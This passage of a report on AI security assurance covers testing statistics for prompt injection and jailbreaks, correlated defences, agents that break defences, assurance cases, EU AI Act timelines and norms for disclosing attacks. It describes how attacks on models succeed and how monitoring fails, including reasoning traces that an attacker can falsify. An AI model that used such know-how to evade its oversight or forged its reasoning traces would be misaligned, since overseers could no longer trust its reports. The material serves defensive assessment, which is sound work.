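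When a test has no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which gives an upper bound of about 2.3%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. If the 300 messages were rewordings of ten basic attacks, the testers would learn a lot about those ten and little about any others. The second assumption is the bigger problem in security, because an attacker looks for the kind of message that the testers left out.

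Willison (2026) discusses a case in which 6,000 attempts at prompt injection had failed. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate, but he writes that the attempts provide no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. He still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

### Many attempts at the same target

A low failure rate per attempt can still be dangerous if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). A test with no successful attacks in 300 trials can't rule out a success rate just under 1%, so a defence that passes it may still be more likely than not to fail within 100 attempts.

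Real attack attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a test by Gray Swan. The last column of this table compares those results with what independent attempts would produce.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

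The likely explanation is that some targets give way quickly and others resist almost everything, so repeated attempts on the resistant ones add little. The simple formula overestimated the attacker's success here, but it could underestimate the success of an attacker who learns from each failure. An owner is better off measuring the attacker's success over a realistic number of attempts than calculating it from a single-attempt rate.

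In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's public testing contest, Zou reported about one policy violation in every 25 chats and a 100% attack success rate. Both figures can be right if the 100% is the share of agents that failed at least once. A buyer who heard only the first figure might conclude that the agents were fairly safe.

Developers differ in which figures they publish. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compares the documents for several models from spring 2026. Anthropic gave results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and for 1 and 200 attempts on coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score based on known attacks, and Google published no results on prompt injection. OpenAI has since included a 15-attempt test in its report on GPT-6 Astra.

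### Layers that miss the same inputs

Owners often combine several imperfect controls, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose an email passes through three filters, each of which misses 10% of hostile messages. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of hostile messages (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all miss the same messages, the combined miss rate is still 10%.

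Even a small shared weakness can make the combined miss rate much higher than it would be if the filters' errors were independent. Suppose 2% of hostile messages get past all three filters for the same reason, and the remaining errors are independent. Each filter still misses 10% in total, but together they miss about 2.05%, roughly twenty times the 0.1% expected if all errors were independent. Adding a fourth filter with the same weakness couldn't bring the rate below 2%. An attacker who discovered the weakness would send only messages that exploit it, and almost all of them would get through.

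Language-model defences are likely to share weaknesses. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a detector built on a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. In the jailbreak experiments, the defences applied to the prompt all depended on the model obeying an instruction about how to treat that prompt. Zou reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks also work on a different model, so buying the filter from another supplier doesn't make its errors independent of the model's.

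The problem also affects systems that combine images, text or other kinds of input. Vassilev and colleagues report that redundant information across inputs doesn't necessarily make a model more robust, even when the attacker alters only one of them, so accurate text may not correct a misleading image.

Owners can measure how often their layers fail together by running every layer on the same hostile inputs and counting the inputs that pass all of them. Many instead test each layer separately and multiply the failure rates, which assumes that the layers fail independently when that is what they need to check. A limit on what the assistant can do, written in ordinary code, is more likely to fail independently of a language-model filter because it doesn't have to recognise hostile text.

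### Rare attacks and false alarms

A detector can perform as its designers promised and still be useless to the people who receive its alarms. Suppose one catches 95% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one message in 10,000 is hostile. Out of a million messages:

- 100 are hostile, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are honest, and the detector flags about 9,999 of them.

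Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, about 1%, are for hostile messages. The rest are for honest ones, so staff who check the alarms will probably stop looking closely.

This problem may not have shown up in the test. If half the test messages were hostile, 99% of the same detector's alarms would have been correct. The difference comes entirely from how common attacks are.

Catching more attacks would hardly help, because even if a detector caught all 100 hostile messages, only 1% of its alarms would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make nearly half of them correct. Adding filters can make matters worse, since three filters that each wrongly flag a different 1% of honest messages will together flag about 3%. An owner who can't reduce the false alarms could have each alarm trigger a minor, reversible response, such as making the assistant handle the flagged message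 without access to its tools, and have people review only a smaller group.

### Defences that interfere with one another

Defences can also weaken each other when combined. A company might want adversarial training against misleading inputs, data cleaning against poisoning, and differential privacy to protect its training records. Researchers usually test each defence alone, so good results for each don't show that the combination works.

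In *Landseer* (2026), Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues built software to test defences together. They began with 35 published methods. Eleven had no public code, four were for tables instead of images, and six had faults the team couldn't repair. They put 11 of the remaining 14 into the system and generated more than 700 combinations, using a small image classifier and the CIFAR-10 photographs.

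They first compared 15 pairs with earlier research. In eight of them, at least one measure of performance became noticeably worse. The table includes some of those pairs and some new ones.

| Combination | Result |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, with differential privacy applied in use | Conflict |
| Adversarial training, with backdoor removal after training | Conflict |
| Removal of outliers before training, with differential privacy during training | No conflict |
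| Removal of outliers before training, with adversarial training | Both measures improved by more than 5% |
| Adversarial training, with a second robustness method after training | Robustness improved by more than 5% |

In this experiment, data cleaning and adversarial training helped each other as long as the cleaning came first, although it had seemed plausible that cleaning would interfere by discarding unusual but honest examples. Order mattered in other combinations too. Removing outliers before adding a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the model's owner, worked better than the reverse, but only when a third defence was present, so testing the two defences by themselves would not have revealed the difference.

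Predicting conflicts between defences without testing them together is unreliable. Sharma and colleagues describe earlier researchers whose method predicted that adversarial training and backdoor removal would work together, but the defences conflicted when those researchers combined them.

The study shows that defences can interact, but its individual results may not carry over to other systems. It covers one data set and one small network, with one choice of settings for each defence. Sharma and colleagues count a change of 2% as interference but accept differences of up to 3% as normal variation when reproducing published results, so some of the smaller effects may be chance. They also describe measuring robustness on a data set of adversarial examples, and the improvement from combining two robustness methods might shrink or disappear if testers adapted their attacks to the pair.

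### Can AI agents do the testing?

Adaptive testing needs people who understand both the defence and the attacks, and few organisations employ them. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to find out whether language models could do some of this work. It contains 51 image-classifier defences from real research code and 24 simplified defences from a training course. An agent succeeds if it reduces a classifier's accuracy by more than half.

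In March 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded against 18 of the 24 simplified defences, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet against 11 of the 51 real ones. The cost ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so the most expensive model could attempt all 75 for about $280. In the version published later that year (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a combination of agents succeeded against 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the real ones.

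Today's models are much better at software tasks than these older agents, so the figures probably understate what agents can now do. *Claudini* (2026) describes research agents as a step towards fully automated adaptive testing. OpenAI already uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train and test its models.

An agent's success is more informative than its failure. Anyone can verify a success by running the altered images through the classifier, although Carlini and colleagues caution that they may have used a simplified or badly configured version of some defences. A failure may have nothing to do with security, and a designer could get a good score just by using old code. No model succeeded against any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of one software library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

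Code that doesn't run also hinders human testers. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers that described a defence and provided code, but could get the defences from only 46 of them working. Cheap agents may help repair such code. They cost a few dollars per attempt, for attackers as well as owners. That price gives the owner of a system that already runs good reason to repeat adaptive tests after every significant change, with human experts concentrating on what the agents fail to break.

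### Limits that testing cannot remove

Vassilev and colleagues cite two theoretical results that apply however good the testing is. The first is that no model-based filter can prevent every impermissible output. The second is that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack.

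According to one result, inputs unlike those a model learned from cannot be detected reliably when they overlap with familiar ones. The owner of a résumé screener faces this problem, since a résumé written to mislead the model may look just like an honest one.

Defences can still be useful despite such results. A filter could fail to stop every harmful output and still stop all but one in a million. The second result shows that a triggering prompt exists, but not how long an attacker would need to find it. Under either result, ordinary code can still block a payment after the model has been fooled.

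Defenders can make attacks take longer. Vassilev and colleagues argue that adversarial testing before release remains useful because it can close off many routes and make a successful attack harder than most would-be attackers are able or willing to attempt. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* supports this. For certain kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as they had for a model released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

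The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested, and protection varied between models and types of request. Its figure also measures the effort of human experts. Needing several hours of skilled work may deter a casual attacker, but it is less of a deterrent if an AI agent can do the work for a few dollars, and probably no deterrent if the target is a company's payment system. Vassilev and colleagues advise organisations that trust models with high-stakes decisions to consider measures beyond adversarial testing.

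## What can an assurance statement claim?

No amount of testing rules out every attack, so anyone who vouches for a system has to decide what to claim. Most documents that match threats to controls don't address this problem. SAFE-AI is an exception, because its grid has a column for what the controls don't cover.

### Residual risk in words

Kressel and colleagues give each threat in the grid a note on residual risk, and several are unusually frank. They rely mainly on access control to prevent the loss or corruption of a model, but add that it doesn't address insiders, who already have access. For model poisoning, they warn that the possible routes of attack are so many and so poorly known that attacks "may be undetected even with vigilant monitoring and testing".

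Their note on data poisoning concerns the trusted data, or "ground truth", that owners compare new data against. This trusted data may be incomplete, or unlike the data the system receives in use. If most of a company's past applicants came from one region, for example, honest résumés from elsewhere could look suspicious, while a poisoned résumé that imitated the old ones would pass.

The framework's notes vary in how strongly they are worded. Kressel and eight colleagues expect "little residual risk" from attacks on the power supply if the owner plans properly. They call denial of service "somewhat mitigated" and carefully crafted malicious input "difficult to prevent". None of these notes includes a failure rate or cites a test, so the differences between them rest on the group's judgement.

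They define residual risk as the risk an organisation must accept, transfer, ignore or manage in some other way, such as by buying insurance. They don't advise on which to choose, and Vassilev and colleagues also deliberately leave organisations to decide what to do given the limits of mitigations. A note such as "somewhat mitigated" gives organisations little information for that decision.

### What an interview can establish

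SAFE-AI's interview questions come with template answers for the owner to complete. The answer on how the owner evaluates a model's robustness against adversarial attacks is that models are "regularly evaluated", followed by a blank for the methods.

An owner who can't fill in that blank probably has no such test, so interviews are a good way to find missing controls. They can also show who is responsible for a control and whether that person understands it. But naming a method shows only that the owner knows of one.

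Some answers are easy to check. Kressel and colleagues suggest asking which permissions each group of users has and whether any role has more than it needs. An assessor can compare the answer with the system's settings.

Other questions encourage false confidence. One asks how the system ensures that nobody had poisoned the data before the organisation acquired it, and the template answer is that the system detects poisoning through some method. The research on backdoors showed that no method can do this reliably without assumptions about the attack. An owner who admits this would depart from the template and might make a worse impression than one who names a product. Another question asks how the owner uses adversarial training to "test" the model, but adversarial training is a way of building a model and doesn't measure its robustness.

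The fullest template answer is about detecting a poisoned model. It calls for a human-labelled test set, a comparison of the model's results with the expected ones, an analysis of the source of any deviation, and a report to the security office. An assessor could ask to see each of these. But the procedure depends on the kind of ground truth that Kressel and colleagues warn about, and a backdoored model would pass if no test example contained the trigger.

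Assessors in US federal practice can also examine records and run tests, so they don't have to rely on interviews alone. After an interview, they could usefully ask to see the latest test report, and ask when the control last failed and how anyone found out.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how much freedom they leave an attacker. The examples are claims about the résumé screener, and the figures are invented.

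| Evidence | A claim it could support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control on file | The portal limits each person to five applications per vacancy | Whether the limit makes any difference to an attack |
| Expert judgement | The limit should make it harder to find a rewording that works | How much harder, and whether the experts are right |
| Fixed test | The screener kept its decision on 95% of a stored set of reworded résumés | Any rewording that isn't in the set |
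| Adaptive test | Testers who knew the design reversed 3% of rejections within 20 attempts | Attackers with more skill, more time or newer methods |
| Certificate | Replacing up to two words with listed synonyms can't change this decision | All other changes, and whether the decision was right |

The ranking applies only among evidence for the same claim. A certificate is the strongest kind of evidence, but the one in the table covers changes to two words, and an applicant can rewrite the whole page, so the employer would learn more from the adaptive test. It is better to choose the claim before looking for evidence, because starting from the strongest available evidence can lead to a claim that nobody needs.

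Expert judgement sometimes deserves more weight than a fixed test. If a specialist can explain why a defence will fail, a high score against easy attacks does not justify ignoring the explanation.

The stronger kinds of evidence also depend on the weaker ones. A test result or a certificate applies to one version of a model, so the owner needs records showing that this version is the one in use.

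### Assurance cases

An assurance case sets out a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. It should also list defeaters, which are reasons the claim might be false or the argument unsound, and explain how the owner has dealt with each one. The format comes from safety engineering, in industries such as nuclear power and rail. Its main advantage is that a critic can find the weak step and challenge it.

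For the screener, the claim might be that an outside applicant can rarely turn a rejection into an invitation just by rewording the application. The evidence is an adaptive test. The argument is that the testers knew at least as much as a real applicant and had at least as many attempts, and that they tested the version now in use.

Defeaters can attack any part of this case:

- **The claim:** recruiters notice a group of invited applicants whose résumés share the same odd phrasing.
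- **The evidence:** the testers recorded some successful rewordings as failures.
- **The argument:** the company has since replaced the component that turns uploaded files into text, so the tested version is no longer the one in use.

The owner can look for each of these, and the search is itself part of the evidence.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2023) presents a complete safety case for a machine learning component of SMIRK, a demonstration emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs in a simulator. The case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that covers scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. It applies only to a very restricted set of driving conditions, which keeps the argument manageable. A safety case deals mainly with hazards that don't adapt, such as bad weather, but a security case must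 also address what an attacker could learn about the system and do in response.

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, makes a security argument with much the same structure. Goujon, an architect at IBM, proposes a design in which AI agents suggest actions and other components authorise them. An enforcement point, made of ordinary deterministic software, stands between the agent and whatever it wants to act on. Before letting an action through, it makes five checks:

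1. The signatures on the authorisation are valid.
2. The policy and the keys behind it are current.
3. The requested action exactly matches the authorised one.
4. The authorisation hasn't expired, and nobody has used it before.
5. The agent isn't in quarantine.

The enforcement point rejects the action if any of the five checks fails. Otherwise, it logs the action before passing it on. Goujon concludes that every admitted action has a verified authorisation and a log entry.

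He also states the assumptions behind this conclusion. The enforcement point must work correctly and lie on every path by which an agent can act, the keys must not be compromised, and the target system must carry out exactly the action that the enforcement point checked. Outside these assumptions, he writes, his two statements "guarantee nothing". The failure of any assumption is therefore a possible defeater. He leaves it to future tests to show that agents cannot bypass the enforcement point, and he doesn't specify how an organisation should protect its keys, so anyone who adopts the design has to supply that part of the case.

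Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only whether an action is authorised, not whether it is harmful. CaMeL, for example, will carry out any action its owner's policies allow, including a harmful one if those policies are badly written.

### Ratings that depend on the attacker

Goujon gives each of his main statements and figures one of four tags. "Theoretically guaranteed" means that a property follows from the design under stated assumptions. A "reasoned heuristic" rests on argument or analogy, a "design target" is a figure that still needs validation, and "empirically measured" means that the value comes from a documented pilot. He tags only the two statements about authorisation and logging as "theoretically guaranteed", and nothing as "empirically measured".

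Without the tags, a reader could mistake a target for a result. One of his targets, for example, is for the system to refuse more than 99% of undesirable actions in a labelled set of attacks. Even if a pilot reached this target, the figure would only measure performance on a fixed test.

He also uses expert judgement to rate six countermeasures against nine threats. One countermeasure is to audit an agent's reasoning trace, the written record of the steps that led to a decision. He gives it two ratings. The trace is good evidence when an agent has made a mistake or unintentionally drifted from its instructions. He rates the audit "none" against an attacker who controls the component that writes the trace, because the attacker can write anything in it. Goujon's chart shades these cells according to the lower rating.

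His "strong" rating for the authorisation system is also conditional. It covers the limit on what an agent can reach, but not abuse within that limit, which he leaves to audit. Together, the two conditions mean that if an attacker takes over an agent and misuses its legitimate permissions, the authorisation system won't stop the misuse and the agent's own account of its reasoning is worthless. The enforcement point's log would still show what the agent did, because the agent doesn't write that log.

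Two threats have no strong countermeasure among the six: an insider who signs a malicious policy with a legitimate key, and a compromised model provider. Goujon lists them anyway so that an organisation can address them. The list sets the minimum scope for a quarterly red-team exercise and defines which risks management formally accepts. A threat missing from the list could therefore go untested without anyone having accepted the risk.

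Other control documents could use conditional ratings with little extra work, and these would show differences that a single rating of "medium" would hide. For the screener, monitoring might be rated useful against a burst of near-identical applications, weak against one carefully reworded résumé, and worthless against someone who controls the monitoring service.

### What European law requires

Some owners will also have to satisfy a regulator. Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the safeguards must address data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. If a system keeps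 learning after release, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, which matters for a screener that learns from hiring decisions it helped to make.

Article 15 doesn't define "appropriate" with a success rate, a test method or a number of attempts. A provider has to argue that the level is appropriate for the system's purpose and the state of the art, and an assurance case is a natural way to make that argument.

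These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date, mainly because standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes AI used in employment among the Annex III systems, so the 2027 date applies to the résumé screener.

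If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. The European Union doesn't say in the amending regulation whether yearly retraining on new applications counts as a significant change, so the screener's provider would need legal advice.

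The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that meets the conditions in that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers them. This legal presumption doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, and it adds no technical evidence to what the provider already has.

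For most Annex III systems, no outside body will check the provider's claims before release. According to the European Union, independent assessment bodies currently have a role only for the biometric systems, so the screener's provider would assess its own compliance. The provider must still prepare technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, which authorities can examine.

The amendments also help companies that build on someone else's system. If an employer turns a supplier's general-purpose AI system into a résumé screener, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The supplier must then give the employer enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing. The supplier can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk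 one. An employer should check for such a clause before buying, because without the supplier's help it may have no evidence about the model.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard numbered prEN 18282, is meant to make the cybersecurity requirements more concrete. It went to national standards bodies for comment in May. In Germany, the public could comment until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft is mainly for organisations that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service. It covers attacks specific to AI but not conventional cybersecurity.

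DIN says the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure adequately achieves a particular security goal. The general guides and control lists mostly lack such criteria. If the final version keeps these criteria, a provider could show that a measure is adequate, where today it can often show only that the measure exists. But a draft has no special legal status. Compliance with a standard creates a presumption of compliance with the Act only after the EU publishes a reference to the finished standard in its Official Journal.

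### A model statement for the résumé screener

The following statement is for an imaginary employer that trained its own screener and runs it on its own premises. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | An outside applicant who rewords a rejected résumé without changing the facts, and who makes up to 20 attempts, obtains an invitation in fewer than 5% of cases. |
| Attacker assumed | An applicant who may use a language model to rewrite text and knows in general how the screener works. The applicant sees only "invited" or "rejected", and has no staff account and no copy of the model. |
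| Controls | Least privilege, impact analysis, vulnerability scanning, threat modelling, exfiltration controls and real-time monitoring. The portal shows no scores and accepts five applications per person for each vacancy. |
| Evidence | *Adaptive test:* independent testers with full knowledge of the design reversed 18 of 600 rejections (3%, with a 95% upper bound of about 4.5%). *On file:* configuration records show that the tested version is the one in use. *Expert judgement only:* monitoring should detect bursts of similar applications. We claim no benefit from it against a single careful applicant. |
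| Exclusions | Insiders, poisoned training data, copying of the model, membership inference, false qualifications, and the accuracy and fairness of decisions about honest applicants. |
| Expiry | The next retraining or six months after the test, whichever comes first. |
| Events that require a retest | A change to the model, the text extraction, the cut-off score or the information applicants see; a leak of the model's parameters; a newly published attack on this kind of model; a confirmed case of successful manipulation. |

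The portal allows only five attempts, but the testers had 20 because an applicant could get around the limit by using false names. They also knew more about the design than the assumed attacker does. Both choices make the test harder to pass, which gives the employer some margin if its assumptions about applicants are slightly wrong. The upper bound still applies only to résumés like the 600 in the test and to attackers no better than the testers.

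The employer has controls against insiders and data theft, but the statement excludes these risks because there are no test results to support a claim about them. Poisoning is the most awkward exclusion, because if the employer hires someone whose misleading résumé got through, the next version of the model may learn to favour the same wording. This is one reason for the statement to expire at each retraining.

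If 200 rejected applicants tried to manipulate the screener in this way, the employer should expect fewer than ten of them to get interview invitations. Recruiters might notice some of these before the interview, but each one could take a place from an honest applicant. Management can decide whether to accept that, have a recruiter read more of the résumés near the cut-off, or stop using the model to reject people.

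## How much attack detail do defensive documents publish?

In its statement about its résumé screener, the employer reports that testers reversed 18 of 600 rejections, but it doesn't include the 18 résumés. They would let an auditor check how hard the testers had tried, but a rejected applicant could also use them to get an interview. Anyone who writes about attacks for defenders must similarly decide how much detail to publish, because attackers can read public documents too.

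### Five levels of detail

A document can describe an attack at several levels of detail. The examples in this table are invented.

| Level | What the reader learns | Example for the screener |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A kind of attack exists | Applicants can evade a screener |
| Conditions | What the attacker needs, and which property fails | An applicant only has to submit text and learn the outcome; the decision loses its integrity |
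| Principle | Why the attack works | The model scores wording as well as qualifications |
| Case | What happened to a particular system | An employer noticed that several invited applicants had used the same odd phrasing |
| Working material | Code, data or text that is ready to use | A program that rewrites résumés to get past the screener |

The order is approximate, because a case study can give the date, victim and losses of an attack and still explain less about the method than a paragraph on the general principle.

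The largest step in detail is from a description to working material, because a reader who has only a description needs skill and time to turn it into an attack. That step is getting smaller, so publishing a full description and withholding only the code protects less than it used to. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns published accounts of jailbreaks into working programs, and acknowledges that this may make misuse easier.

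### What NIST, BSI and MITRE publish

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues mostly stay at the first three levels. They name each attack, state what the attacker needs, outline the principle and cite the research. A reader who wants a procedure has to look for it in the cited papers, which are listed in about 46 pages of references after 60 pages of text. Leaving the procedures to those papers keeps the taxonomy readable but doesn't make any attack secret.

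A good guide to the literature also saves attackers some work. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, argues that collecting such material is justified because it is already public, and that a clearer overview helps defenders and policymakers more than attackers, who could read the several dozen papers anyway. This is plausible for skilled attackers but less convincing for people who would never have read the papers. However, a survey without procedures gives those people little to use.

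BSI's guide to protecting language models contains findings from public sources, so it shouldn't give an attacker anything new. It concentrates on countermeasures because a list of particular attacks would soon be out of date. In the summary that Deutscher Präventionstag reproduces, BSI explains that attacks vary in aim, mechanism, entry point and several other respects, which gives attackers a lot of flexibility.

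MITRE publishes at higher levels of detail, and it varies the audience as well as the content. Anyone can read the case studies in ATLAS. CTID, a MITRE research centre that works with industry, summarises one about Ray, a program for running AI workloads on many computers. Security scans didn't cover a missing permission check in Ray because of a dispute over whether it was a flaw or a feature. Over seven months, attackers stole sensitive information and used other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency. CTID gives an estimate of almost $1 billion for the hijacked machines and computing time. An owner who reads this summary knows to check for exposed Ray systems without needing the attackers' commands.

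More sensitive reports go through a restricted channel. In September 2024 CTID and MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing, through which trusted contributors exchange anonymised data about real incidents. Anonymity makes it easier for a company to admit that it was attacked, but it also leaves the public knowing little about how common attacks are, which is one of the main gaps in the evidence on evasion.

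MITRE has also released code that implements ATLAS techniques. According to MITRE, the ATLAS team and its partners published it in early 2023 as two plugins, Arsenal and Almanac, for CALDERA, an existing tool that imitates attackers so that defenders can test their own networks. The plugins are on a public code-sharing site, so attackers can download them too. The justification is that the techniques were already known, and many defenders lacked a convenient way to test for them.

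The ATLAS catalogue treats published research as a resource for attackers. Kressel and colleagues reproduce its table of techniques, whose reconnaissance column includes searching for public analyses of a system's vulnerabilities (AML.T0001) and for the victim's own research papers (AML.T0000). They add in SAFE-AI that knowledge of a model may leak through academic papers even when the owner controls access to the model. Publishing can still be reasonable, but owners should plan for attackers who have read everything public about the system, and should check what their own researchers have written.

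### The case for detail

To find out whether its system withstands an attack, a security team needs enough detail to run the attack and adapt it, since defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adjust. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) makes this case for publishing a newly found weakness along with its test code, arguing that silence would leave developers unaware of a threat that determined attackers could discover for themselves.

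Secrecy can also hide weak defences. If a vendor reports that its filter stopped 99% of attacks but doesn't reveal which attacks were tested, outsiders can't tell whether the filter is good or the test was easy. Much of the evidence that published defences fail exists because their designers released enough detail for other researchers to break them.

Another argument is that attackers already have the material. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the code for most jailbreaking attacks is public, so malicious users can already produce hostile prompts. This is a good reason not to worry much about publishing another copy of a known attack, but it applies much less to a new one. The argument is also partly circular, because researchers themselves made much of that code public.

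### The case for restraint

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine when publication helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on whether attackers would have found the method anyway, how easily they can use the published research, whether an adequate defence is possible, and whether it would reach the people who need it.

Publishing attack details is often the better choice for ordinary software, because the vendor can fix the faulty code and send the fix to every customer. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers adopted this conclusion from computer security too readily, and that it may not hold for AI.

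Flaws in trained models are hard to fix, which gives defenders reason to doubt whether they should publish attack details. A developer usually can't fix a flaw by correcting one line of code, and retraining takes time and may cover only the examples included in it. Prompt injection still has no complete fix. Downloadable models are even harder to repair because the developer has no control over the copies. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, are especially concerned about attacks that work on many models, are easy to repeat on a large scale, or affect downloadable models that nobody can patch centrally.

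AI systems differ a lot in how quickly they can be fixed. A company that runs its model as an online service can change the service's options or add a limit in ordinary code within days, and every customer gets the change. Publishing an attack on that service after the change is much less risky than publishing one that works on a million downloaded copies.

### Why researchers still disagree

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 over concerns about misuse. Some researchers supported the decision, while others called it futile or a publicity stunt. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) trace such disagreements to beliefs about three things.

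People disagree about whether publishing or withholding is riskier. Publication can help someone do harm, but secrecy can concentrate control over AI in a few rich companies and countries. They also disagree about whether withholding works. It seems pointless if another group will soon release the same thing, although even a short delay might give defenders time to prepare. Finally, they disagree about how dangerous future systems will be. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that if much more dangerous systems were likely to arrive soon, it would be worth developing publication rules before anyone needed them. Models have since become far more capable, which supports this part of their argument for starting early.

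Researchers also have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Whittlestone and Ovadya distinguish what researchers release, when they release it, and to whom. A researcher can publish the full method after a delay, publish a summary at once, or give the code only to people who can repair the system. A related paper, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), adds that openness has several purposes, including letting other researchers check a result, and that some kinds of caution don't interfere with those purposes.

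### A benchmark that withholds its attacks

In October 2026, MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, published one of the most detailed recent arguments for partial release. For its jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues gave eight downloadable models 264 harmful requests, first as written and then altered with known jailbreak methods. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

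They publish each model's overall result, the scoring rules, the measured error rates, and results for broad categories of attack and harm. They withhold the names of specific attacks, the transformed prompts and the code. This is meant to prevent misuse and to protect the test, since developers could train on published prompts and raise their scores without making their models more robust. JailbreakBench, an older benchmark, instead requires people who submit attacks to make them public so that others can repeat the results.

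Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged it by its worst realistic harm rather than the harm expected in a typical case. They considered, among other things, how severe and widespread the harm could be, and whether attackers mainly lacked information or physical resources. For weapons capable of mass harm, they don't expect to ever publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models.

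MLCommons made the opposite decision about child sexual exploitation, even though such material has no lawful use. Child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help the organisations that respond to these crimes. MLCommons plans to publish them, but only with margins of error, which it can't yet calculate properly. The present benchmark withholds the results because they might be inaccurate, and inaccurate results can do harm even if they don't help attackers.

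Withholding the attacks makes the benchmark harder to check. MLCommons keeps the full records for authorised auditors and researchers, but the only review Maple and colleagues mention was done by a member organisation and covered the attack implementations. Several of the benchmark's authors work for companies that build AI models. Controlled access would be more convincing if an auditor with no stake in the results had used it and published the findings.

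### Telling the developer first

In coordinated disclosure, researchers tell the affected developers about a flaw, give them time to respond, and publish afterwards. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this procedure after discovering that someone with ordinary query access could recover part of the parameters of commercial language models. In NIST's terms, this is model extraction. Their blog post on the work gives the timeline:

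- **2020:** The researchers have the idea but see no interesting use for it.
- **October 2023:** They realise that it would work on commercial services.
- **November 2023:** They build a demonstration.
- **December 2023:** They notify every service they know to be vulnerable. They also tell several popular services that aren't, in case a variant works there.
- **Early 2024:** After a standard 90-day period, Google changes its service. OpenAI follows on 3 March.
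- **March 2024:** The researchers publish.

OpenAI gave the researchers permission before they extracted any of its models' parameters, and it helped confirm the results. The researchers then deleted the data, and they left the sizes of two OpenAI models out of the publication.

The paper that followed describes the method in full. By the time the researchers published it, the companies' changes had made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. This was still a favourable case for disclosure, because a few companies ran all the known vulnerable services and each could protect its customers by restricting an optional feature. Waiting ninety days would achieve much less for a flaw that developers can remove only by retraining, or one in a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

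Researchers don't always notify developers before publishing. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its author withheld the exact prompts from the public and offered the full materials to researchers on request, but didn't notify the three companies beforehand because the general approaches were already well known. That reason is weak, because a developer can know that an approach exists without knowing that its latest model is vulnerable to it, and sending each company the exact prompts would have taken little effort.

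### Where to send a report

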